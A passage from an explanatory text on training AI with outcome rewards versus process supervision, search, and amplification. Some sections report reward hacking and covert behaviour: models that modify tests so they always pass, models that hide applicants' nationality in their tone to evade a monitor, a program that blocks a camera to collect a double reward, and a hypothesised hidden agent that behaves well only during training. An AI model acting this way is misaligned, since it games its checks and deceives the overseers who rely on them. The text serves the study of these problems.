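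With ten submissions per problem and no grouping, the largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems from 1,000 samples, 23.9% from 10,000, 28.2% from 100,000 and 31.8% from a million. Each tenfold increase in samples brought a smaller improvement. On about 10% of problems, no sample passed even the example tests. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so Li and colleagues saw improving the model as an effective way to avoid the enormous amount of computation needed for more samples.

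AlphaCode also went beyond plain imitation. Its training data labelled each program as correct or incorrect, and at test time the prompt always specified a correct one. This is the same method as prompting a model trained to imitate for a good result. The training also included a form of offline reinforcement learning, which helped the model concentrate on solutions to which it already assigned high probability.

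### When search beats the best known human result

In best-of-n, every attempt starts from the same place. AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, builds on its own earlier attempts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop like this:

1. The user supplies a simple starting program and a function that scores programs.
2. The system puts a promising program from its database into a prompt, along with others as inspiration.
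3. A language model proposes a change.
4. The system runs the changed program, scores it, stores it and returns to step 2.

Suppose a discovery takes 15 changes and the model has a one-in-ten chance of proposing each one when it is needed. The model would make all 15 together in only one of every 10¹⁵ attempts. If each change raises the score, the system can keep it and move on to the next, so about 150 proposals are enough. The loop can therefore reach programs that the model would essentially never write in a single attempt. It works less well when a program has to get worse before it gets better, although keeping a varied database of programs helps.

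In one case, AlphaEvolve made a chain of 15 changes to a program, which then found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier attempts, the results were clearly worse.

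These results are superhuman in the strict sense that nobody had achieved them before, but some of the improvements are tiny. For example, the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems and advised on how to set them up. The Gemini models that AlphaEvolve used had probably also been trained with some reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from its results how far search could take a model trained only by imitation.

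AlphaEvolve also outperformed deep reinforcement learning at finding a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google chose AlphaEvolve's short formula for its performance and because it was easier to understand and debug. Google says the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

Later work has extended the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that uses openly available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to help design a better optimisation algorithm, which lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent ω to 2.371177. Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and the method taught in schools has an exponent of 3. Google DeepMind's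 post *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in chip design, DNA sequencing and delivery routes. It also describes a model for planning electricity flows, which the company says now finds workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%.

All these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. Writing an evaluator can be a lot of work, and the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

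### Sampling without a verifier

Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), asked whether a base model, without a verifier or further training, could match a model trained with reinforcement learning. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1 and samples from the result. Low-temperature sampling instead sharpens the probabilities for each token separately, which can lead to a different answer.

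For example, suppose a model begins with step X 60% of the time and step Y 40% of the time. Ten equally likely continuations follow X, and only one follows Y. A low temperature favours X because it is the more likely first step. But each complete answer that begins with X has a probability of 6%, compared with 40% for the one that begins with Y. With α = 4, the method produces the Y answer 99.5% of the time.

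A program can't list every possible answer, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. On maths, coding and science questions, it scored nearly as well as versions of the same models trained by reinforcement, and sometimes better. This suggests that much of what reinforcement added to those models was a stronger preference for answers to which they already assigned high probability.

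The method depends on likely answers also being good ones. In the running example, it would choose method A almost every time and succeed 60% of the time. The tests used short, self-contained prompts, so they don't show that the method works on long tasks. Unlike a model trained by reinforcement, it also needs extra computation for every answer.

### Amplification and distillation

A developer can avoid running a search every time by training the model to copy the results. In *amplification*, a slow system makes many calls to a model and produces better work than the model could with one call. In *distillation*, a model learns to produce the same work directly. The developer can then build a new slow system out of the improved model and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by copying the moves its own search selected.

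Copying a search doesn't always preserve its advantage. In the running example, best-of-4 with a perfect verifier succeeds 98.2% of the time, but only about 15% of the attempts it keeps use method B. A model that copies those attempts succeeds about 65% of the time when it works alone. Most of the search's advantage came from having four chances, which the model can't copy. In Go, the search can identify the better of two moves before anyone plays it, so the network has more to learn.

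Paul Christiano proposed using amplification and distillation to build capable systems that remain safe. A person would work on a hard question with the help of many copies of a model, each answering a smaller question. The model would learn to imitate the whole team's answers, and the person would then work with copies of the improved model. In principle, this could take a model past human level without rewarding outcomes, because the improvement comes from more thinking.

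Yudkowsky very much liked the scheme's use of imitation, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, while a system trained to win people's approval might learn to manipulate them. But in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky doubted that the scheme as a whole could work.

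Yudkowsky doubted whether small pieces of thinking add up to deep understanding. Christiano's training method could only use examples of people working for about a day, since nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky imagined assistants who know arithmetic at the start of the day and can learn algebra by the end of it. He didn't see how any number of them could invent an advanced optimisation method based on calculus, unless they blindly followed the steps of a program that none of them understood. In that case, their good intentions would no longer control what the whole system did.

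He also thought that Go was a misleading example. AlphaGo's search ends in a win or a loss, so training has an outside standard to improve against. A developer could instead start with a network that plays somewhat better Go when it runs for longer, train a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, and then run the second network for longer still. If the original network's play stops improving at some point, nothing in this procedure pushes play past that point, because no one checks who wins.

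Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far difficult thinking can be broken into parts, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

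Yudkowsky's other main worry was that imitating an expert exactly is harder than outperforming one. It should be easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shusaku's. Christiano agreed, and said his approach didn't rely on perfect imitation. He would need separate methods for overseeing the model and making it reliable, and he regarded both as hard problems.

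If Christiano is right that difficult thinking can be broken into smaller parts, amplification could replace a lot of outcome feedback in subjects where careful thought is enough, such as mathematics. It would help less where the answer depends on facts nobody has observed yet. For example, many assistants can reason about whether a drug will work, but someone eventually has to test it on patients.

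### Copying only the successes

A simpler form of distillation uses outcomes explicitly. The model makes many attempts, a verifier discards the failures, the model trains on the rest, and the process repeats. Researchers call this family of methods *expert iteration*. A well-known version for language models is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they trained it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

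Although each training step looks like ordinary imitation, the method is outcome-based reinforcement without a baseline at the start of each round. Training the model to copy an attempt a moves it in the direction ∇ln p(a), and the policy-gradient formula multiplies this same direction by the reward r(a). If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successful attempts contribute to the policy gradient, just as they do when the model is trained to copy only its successes. Zelikman and colleagues point out this connection to policy gradients.

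In the running example, each round multiplies the odds of B over A by the ratio of their success rates, 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. B's share of attempts rises from 10% to 15% after one round, 53% after five and 92% after ten. Asking a perfect copy for someone who had succeeded ten times in a row also gave 92%, but that required data from people with such records, whereas here the evidence comes from the model's own attempts.

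Expert iteration has the same weakness with rare methods as reinforcement does. Each round multiplies the odds of C over B by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the model starts by using C once in a million attempts, C needs about 280 rounds to catch up with B, and each round has to include enough attempts for C to appear at all. Cheating also spreads this way. Each round multiplies the odds of method D, which changes the test so that it always passes, over A by 1.67. Even without deliberate cheating, the model will copy bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

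### Where the outcome feedback goes

Search can replace outcome-based training when someone can write an accurate test, the test takes few resources to run, and a failed attempt does no harm. AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems meet these conditions. Results still guide the search, because each finished program's score determines what goes into later prompts, but the network itself doesn't have to change.

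When nobody can write such a test, developers usually train a verifier on outcome feedback. Cobbe and colleagues needed to know which final answers were right, and Nakano and colleagues needed people to compare finished answers. Using a verifier this way avoids reinforcement learning, but developers still have to collect judged results and worry about answers that fool the judge. Voting, Karan and Du's sampling, and Christiano's amplification don't need judged outcomes, as long as the model or the people involved reason well enough.

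Even when search works, training often takes fewer attempts overall. Suppose ten rounds of expert iteration take 1,000 attempts each. Best-of-4 needs three extra attempts for every job, so training uses fewer attempts in total after about 3,300 jobs. The trained model in the example succeeds 92% of the time with one attempt. With two attempts and a perfect verifier, it would succeed over 99% of the time, so a developer with enough compute for both has a good reason to combine them.

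Search is harder to use for long projects in the real world. A programmer can run four versions of a function and keep the best one, but a company can't launch a product four times to the same customers and do the same. It could instead have a model write four plans and use a verifier to choose one before acting. The verifier would then have to predict each plan's outcome, and it would have to learn to do that largely from the outcomes of earlier plans.

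## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

A developer could train a verifier to choose between business plans using an experienced manager's judgements of which plan, or which next move, looks best, rather than data on how earlier plans turned out. If this works well enough, a model that is never rewarded for results could still do better than the people it copies.

### Ought's case for supervising the process

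Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this approach in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They place AI systems on a spectrum, from those trained as a whole to produce good final results to those in which people divide the task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, even though they had no results from very similar telescopes.

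One of their examples is a system that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns to decide on trades, product launches and hiring from the returns that followed, so it favours whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. In an intermediate version, people still choose the actions in advance, but a model that predicts long-term returns picks between those that look about equally good.

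To build a process-based system, developers have to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of reviewing the evidence on whether to take iron supplements. A reviewer could clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study is relevant and well designed, discard the bad ones and combine the rest. People can demonstrate or judge any of these steps fairly quickly, even if the full review takes weeks. The system could also learn to divide up the task, which is itself a short task.

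If developers rewarded the steps, they wouldn't need thousands of recordings of month-long projects or have to wait a month for each reward. Ought was especially interested in work where outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over several decades or planning AI policy. For a thirty-year forecast, judging the reasoning is the only way to get any feedback.

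Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether long tasks divide up this neatly in the case of amplification. Stuhlmüller and Byun also conceded that training the whole system on a single measure could almost always raise that measure, and they expected this to attract developers to training on outcomes.

### Christiano's stricter definition

Ought's process-based adviser learns by imitation, so "process-based" doesn't necessarily mean reinforcement learning. In an online discussion in 2023, Christiano described *process-based reinforcement learning*, in which the reward for an action does not depend on the consequences of executing it. An overseer evaluates the action itself, perhaps after reading a justification or debate about it or talking to AI assistants. For example, a manager would score an email before anyone sends it, rather than waiting for the customer's reply.

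Christiano wanted to use these rewards, instead of imitation, to distil slow reasoning into a model. He thought imitation significantly impairs performance and creates artefacts. For instance, a model trained to copy a team's report gets a penalty for every unexpected choice of words, while a model rewarded for the report's quality can use different wording. He thought the two methods were about equally safe, and guessed that switching to process-based rewards might reduce the chance of a fatally uncompetitive system by 30%.

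He still saw a good chance that rewarding steps wouldn't be competitive enough. Developers would then need new techniques, or would have to use outcomes carefully. The person he was debating preferred larger imitation models, and also pointed out that an overseer's deliberations are part of the world, so a persuasive proposal can affect the people who discuss it even if nobody carries it out.

### How a model can outperform its judges

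People can often recognise good work that they wouldn't have produced. Suppose the people in the running example can correctly estimate how often methods A and B succeed, but mostly use A out of habit. If a developer uses their estimates to reward the model, the model will learn to use B every time and will succeed 95% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the people who judged it.

The estimates also make training less noisy. With pass-or-fail rewards, more than half of the updates in this example push the model away from B. With the estimates as rewards, every update pushes it towards B, because the reward for trying A is always below average and the reward for trying B is always above it.

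Rewarding steps helps more on longer tasks. If two options differ by 1 percentage point in success rate, it would take about 40,000 attempts to detect the difference from outcomes. A rater who picks the better option only 60% of the time would identify it equally reliably in about 100 judgements, provided that the rater's mistakes are independent. But if the rater consistently prefers the worse option, more judgements only make the model more likely to choose it.

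Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove that under ideal conditions a model can at least match the expert who judges its actions. Each action's score is its immediate reward plus the total reward the expert could expect by acting as usual afterwards. A model that always takes the highest-scoring action does at least as well as the expert from every situation. The proof uses a standard result in reinforcement learning. If each of the model's actions would be at least as good as the expert's own with the expert taking over afterwards, then choosing such actions at every step can't lower the expected total reward.

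The theorem assumes exact ratings, but real raters will make mistakes. If people think method C (99% success) looks odd and guess that it works half the time, the model will avoid it. A step can also be good only because of the steps that follow it. For example, a chess move might win if the player follows it with nine moves the expert would never consider. An expert who imagines playing on as usual will correctly say that the move is bad *for the expert*, and the model won't learn it.

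In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave some early evidence that judgements can teach more than examples. They trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters either to imitate good answers or to distinguish better answers from worse ones, then measured how accurately each kind identified the better answers. Training on comparisons worked much better on three tests where answers range from bad to good, such as judging the quality of a summary, but made little difference on six tests where answers are simply right or wrong, such as judging whether code passes its tests.

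These tests measured how well models recognise good answers, not how well they produce them. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to recognition, because a model can use the differences it recognises as its reward. The tests also compared whole answers, so they support learning from people's judgements in general more than they support judging each step.

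### A comparison on school maths problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback directly in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used the same collection of school maths problems as Cobbe and colleagues, and a 70-billion-parameter language model. Some versions of the model learned to imitate full written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process-based. Others started from a prompt with five worked examples and learned only from whether their final answers were right.

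They also trained two kinds of verifier, one on final answers and one on labels for individual steps. To produce the step labels, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labels. When they used the step verifier for reinforcement learning, they treated each step as its own episode. The model proposed 96 next steps, a program kept the one with the highest score, and this repeated until the model gave an answer. They then trained the model to copy the resulting solutions.

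Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step:

| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers, with majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, with an answer-trained verifier choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |
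| Imitation, with a step-trained verifier choosing | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the answer-trained verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the step-trained verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding right answers gave nearly the same accuracy as imitating full solutions, with only one to four tokens of human-provided information per problem instead of hundreds. But it led to much more flawed reasoning. In one solution, the model wrote that a character "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right total.

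When the model was limited to a single best guess, imitation alone gave wrong answers 41.1% of the time. Adding a direct reward for right answers reduced this to 35.0%, and adding the step-trained verifier's reward instead reduced it to 34.4%. Rewarding steps therefore improved on imitation about as much as rewarding answers directly. Using the answer-trained verifier as the reward gave the lowest error rate, 31.2%.

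That verifier was less outcome-based than it sounds, because its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other kinds of work, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates customers into reporting that they are satisfied.

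The figures for flawed reasoning are imprecise because they come from raters who checked 200 problems per model and sometimes disagreed. The 3.4% figure would be 0% if a solution counted as flawed only when both raters found a mistake, and 6.8% if one rater were enough, so we can't conclude anything from the gap between 3.4% and 3.8%.

### Better verifiers for harder problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for judging steps. It used harder competition problems and a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained and lightly prepared. People labelled each step of the model's solutions as good, bad or unclear, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A verifier trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution.

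The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when this verifier chose among many solutions to each one. The verifier beat both majority voting and a verifier trained on final answers, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 more recent questions from maths and science exams, it chose correct answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

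The verifiers in this comparison learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their large step verifier in place of human labellers, so that every small verifier could learn from the same solutions. Step labels gave the best results with every amount of data they tested. Whole-solution labels from the large verifier worked better than labels from checking the final answer, probably because solutions that are right by luck pass that check.

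Developers worry that safer training methods will make models less capable, an effect called the *alignment tax*. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* argues that judging steps is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. It emphasises that this method also improved results, so there was no sign of an alignment tax in this setting.

However, Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that step labels can produce a better verifier for search, but not that rewarding steps produces a better policy than rewarding answers. The labelling also relied on outcomes. To avoid wasting the labellers' time, the researchers favoured solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that reached the wrong answer. In the experiments with smaller models, this selection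 made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. It requires knowing the correct answer, which nobody would have when labelling a thirty-year forecast.

The tasks were also very short. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) found an average of 7.7 steps per solution in a sample of 150 of these problems. Cotra's imagined research project could take millions of timesteps. At one minute per label, 800,000 labels would take nearly seven years of full-time work. If each of the 75,000 solutions had 10,000 steps, labelling every step at the same rate would take more than 6,000 years.

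Lightman and colleagues also labelled each solution only up to its first mistake. This suits a short proof, which one mistake can ruin, but a model working on a long project needs feedback on how it recovers from mistakes.

### Step scores that depend on results

Developers can avoid most of the human labelling by estimating each step's value from final answers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method. A program takes a partly finished solution, has a model complete it many times, and counts how many completions reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 completions succeed after step four but only 2 of 16 after step five, the program gives step five a low score.

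This method produces detailed feedback with little effort, but the feedback is based on outcomes. The method needs a final answer that a program can check, so it can't help with Ought's forecasts and policies. It also rewards any step that makes a good score more likely, including a dishonest one. If a model secretly changes a test at step five and all 16 completions then pass, step five gets the highest possible score.

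Farquhar and colleagues observed this problem in an experiment with loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. When the reward for rewriting depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided afterwards, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text. It didn't learn to do this when the reward came from ratings that didn't depend on the actual decision.

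### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Honest ratings of each step don't fully solve the problem either. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives a step credit for later rewards, so if step three makes the rater at step nine easier to fool, training will reinforce step three. MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes the later rewards and adds the rater's estimate of how useful the step will be:

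credit for step i = rᵢ + approvalᵢ

In a podcast interview with David Lindner, who helped develop MONA at Google DeepMind, Filan (2025) describes this as optimising actions according to whether a person thinks those actions are generally good. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only when the rater can see the point of the plan. As in Christiano's definition, the approval can't depend on what actually happens after the action.

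Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks, each with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA received a lower reward during training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

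In the loan task, ordinary reinforcement learning again led the model to convey nationality in its summaries, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. In one case, the model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it said the same finances left "very little disposable income". MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, though. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone.

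A third task was set in a simple grid and used no language model. The program was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would end the episode when it detected the box going in. A program trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for a double reward. The program trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

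The evidence is still limited to very simple tasks. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model to behave like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much. They also tried an auction, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the bidders to collude, but the bidders never settled on a way to do it, so the experiment couldn't show a benefit from MONA. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests.

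### What MONA costs in performance

MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the rater can't see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. They think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still catch and fix most reward hacking.

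A developer can compromise by giving each step credit for the next few rewards. In the grid task, this helped when the ratings were inaccurate, but when the credit covered enough later rewards, the program went back to blocking the camera. Better raters, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, could recognise more good strategies, but they might also approve of bad ones. If traders noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the summary would get a high rating.

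Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, argues that the loss in capability would be much greater than this suggests. He considers a system that thinks in isolation, with no time limit, and then proposes a step. An auditor occasionally scores a proposal before anyone carries it out. Byrnes accepts that this would avoid reinforcing harmful actions that nobody noticed, but he doubts that such a system could get anything significant done.

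One of his reasons is that the auditor lacks context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor can see that this is a reasonable question. But the AI is rewarded only for steps the auditor approves, so the auditor would have to recognise that this question advances the design while thousands of similar ones don't. To do so reliably, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

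Byrnes expects particular trouble with gathering information. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is only worthwhile if the AI really is unsure, and the auditor can't check whether it is. Training therefore favours requests that sound useful to someone in the AI's position, which may not be the ones it needs. He also gives move 37 as an example of a good action this training would rule out.

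These objections matter little for an eight-step maths solution, because the rater can read all of it, but they are much more serious for a project that has been running for three weeks. An AI judge might help with the problem of context, since it could read the whole project record quickly, but it might also share the model's blind spots.

Pretraining may also make the auditor's job easier than Byrnes suggests. A language model that has learned from people's work already tends to take steps that advance a project, so the ratings only have to improve on that tendency without destroying it, rather than single out the one useful proposal from thousands. It is unclear how long the tendency would last under heavy training on ratings.

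Byrnes says his argument assumes that future AI will learn more like a human brain than like a language model, and that the approach may put current systems at no disadvantage or even help them. He also worried that there were good counter-arguments he hadn't found. His January and September 2025 updates only identify the idea with MONA and add that name to the title.

### Grading proofs and using rubrics

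Mathematical proofs are well suited to judging the work itself, because a proof is valid only if its steps are. DeepSeek had rejected step rewards for its R1 model, but it rewarded good proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025). Experts first graded a set of proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a serious flaw. A verifier model learned to predict these grades and list the problems it found. Another model checked whether those problems were real, because the verifier could otherwise learn to give the right grade while inventing problems to justify it.

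DeepSeek then used the verifier's grades to train a model to write proofs, and also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult competition for university students, using a lot of extra computation at test time. This is good evidence that a model can reach an extremely high level without a reward for matching a known final answer. But the grades were for finished proofs, and a correct grade settles whether a proof works, whereas a business plan can lose money even if every expert gives it full marks.

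For work without such a clear standard, developers can use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric for business advice gives 5 points for identifying the main risk, 3 for using the latest sales figures and 2 for proposing a cheap trial. A judge, usually another language model, checks each criterion, and advice that meets only the first and last gets 7 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. A rubric is easier to apply consistently than a general impression, but a model can learn to mention everything on the list without giving good advice. The model also gets no points for a good idea that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate.

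A rubric can also include results, such as whether sales rose, so a developer who uses one may still be rewarding outcomes. Step rewards for agents can likewise be combined with outcome rewards. ReflectPO, for example, rewards both completing the task and recovering from errors. Such combinations give the model more frequent feedback on a long task, and the reward for the result can still teach it things its raters wouldn't have recognised, including ways to cheat.

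## Why developers were expected to choose outcome rewards, and what they chose

Developers can train models with step ratings, rubrics and search, either alongside outcome rewards or instead of them. The last premise of the 2022 argument is that competition makes developers choose whatever training makes their models most capable.

### What a small advantage is worth

Customers who buy an AI system's work see the work and the price. Most of them care how the developer trained the model only if the training affects one of those.

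On long projects, a small difference in skill can be worth a lot. Suppose a project has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and a finished project is worth $10,000. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of the time, so each attempt is worth about $3,700 on average. A model that gets 99.5% right finishes 61% of the time, so each attempt is worth about $6,100. A customer should be willing to pay up to $2,400 more per attempt for the second model.

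The advantage shrinks if the models can correct their own mistakes. If both repair 90% of them, one model finishes 90% of projects and the other 95%, and the better one is worth only about $460 more. So the competitive pressure should be strongest for long work in which mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

A developer with the better model can spend its extra revenue on training the next one, so a rival that refuses to use outcome rewards may fall further behind with each model. Cotra expected the pressure to extend beyond companies. She thought that if enormously powerful AI could be built, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and everyone else would feel at least some pressure to get there first. It seemed to her that many safety researchers hoped companies would become more careful once their models entered a "dangerous zone". She was substantially less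 optimistic, though she thought worldwide coordination was possible with a lot of preparation.

Customers may not put much pressure on developers to avoid outcome rewards. Cotra argued that reward training with simple fixes could correct the faults that stop a model from selling, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting an entire codebase. A company could then have a product its customers trust without having reduced the risk of an AI takeover at all.

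### Why safer training might cost more

In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra considers amplification and a related proposal called *debate*. Both are meant to break a claim that is hard to judge into smaller claims, until each is as easy to judge as whether ice floats in water. She knew of no demonstration that this works for a question like "Is this action honest and harmless?" The only systematic study of debate she knew of used people in place of models and concluded that dishonest debaters often had a way to win.

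Even a version that worked might need more computing or data than ordinary reward training, because acquiring knowledge could be much easier than explaining it. For example, a model might learn from thousands of test results which chip layouts run fastest but be unable to give a reason an engineer could check. A company that insisted on reasons would have to reject good layouts or pay for long investigations. Cotra worried that this would create a lot of pressure to "cut corners" and go back to something like her baseline recipe.

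Ought's claim that training a whole system on one measure can almost always raise that measure is close to a mathematical truism. Let M(θ) be the system's score when its adjustable values are θ, and let θ₀ be the values it has after people have supervised each step. Then

max M(θ) ≥ M(θ₀)

because the developer always has the option of keeping θ₀. Gradient descent may not find the maximum, and a higher M can come at the expense of everything M leaves out. But a developer can start from a process-based system, adjust all its parts together, and keep the new version only if M goes up. Ought warns that the parts then stop doing the jobs people gave them, and soon nobody can interpret them in isolation.

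A developer can make this change gradually. One of Ought's examples is a search engine that answers sub-questions about each page, such as whether its author is an expert, and combines the answers. The developer might first set how much each answer counts based on users' ratings, then use the ratings to train the parts that answer the sub-questions, and eventually drop the sub-questions.

Ought also expected developers to choose outcome training for reasons that had less to do with its quality. DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and Ought thought their researchers preferred outcome training even where it worked worse. If so, developers' use of outcome rewards is weaker evidence that those rewards work best. But Ought also noted that in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training had replaced carefully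 structured systems and worked much better. In 2022 it thought either approach could still prevail, and that impressive results from step feedback, or new laws, could change developers' habits.

### Tasks whose results come too late

Competition can't force a developer to use a reward based on outcomes that nobody can observe in time, such as the results of Ought's multi-decade forecasts. If no company can wait thirty years to score a forecast, a company that judges the reasoning instead is not at a disadvantage.

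Buyers in such a market can't check the forecasts either, so competition may reward the most convincing ones. A company could train its model on whether customers renew their subscriptions, which is an outcome it would see within a year, but renewals are weak evidence of whether the forecasts are right.

Ought thought AI could exceed human ability much more easily where feedback comes quickly, for example at keeping people watching videos, designing toxic molecules or persuading someone in a short conversation. On this view, competition produces strong outcome-trained systems for short tasks, while AI for policy and long-term planning progresses more slowly. The 2022 forecasts also depend here on skills transferring to longer tasks.

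Developers have at least lengthened the tasks. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview that reinforcement learning for now covered periods of a week at most, not years. A week is much longer than a maths problem takes, but short compared with developing a drug.

### Whether human-level work would be enough

Outcome training could add value beyond what fast, cheap copies of competent people provide, though developers could perhaps have stopped at the copies. Suppose a person charges $10,000 to attempt a project worth $20,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. Using a model that copies people, with the same success rate but a cost of $100, saves $9,900 per attempt. If an outcome-trained model also costs $100 but succeeds 90% of the time, it adds another $6,000 in expected value per attempt.

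In this example, most of the economic benefit comes from copying. But a customer choosing between the two models will compare them with each other, not with the person, and will buy the outcome-trained one unless it costs $6,000 more. So copying could be valuable enough to transform the economy, and customers could still choose outcome-trained models over those trained only to copy.

The gap is much smaller if the customer can cheaply check each attempt and try again after a failure. The copying model then costs an average of $167 per success, and the outcome-trained model costs $111. But a developer also needs a cheap, reliable check to train on outcomes, so where one exists, the outcome-trained model would be relatively easy to build.

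In his 2023 online discussion of process-based reinforcement learning, Christiano thought human-level AI that reasons in writing might be competitive enough, but guessed it wouldn't be.

### Cohen and Christiano on restraint

Christiano was debating Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought governments could stop the competition by restricting the most dangerous kind of training. Cohen's case depends partly on the claim that the alternative, imitation learning, is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. They conclude that a model that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

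Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve some part of the model that pursues its own aims. In one, a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, and the part that decides might seek power so that it can predict better. They reply that this part has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation, so in the simplest model it could form of its own influence, that influence ends when the computation does.

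Another objection is that the model might contain a hidden agent that copies people faithfully during training so that it can act differently afterwards. During training, this agent would only approve the output of the part that does the copying. Cohen and Hutter expect gradient descent to replace it with something simpler or put its parts to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network.

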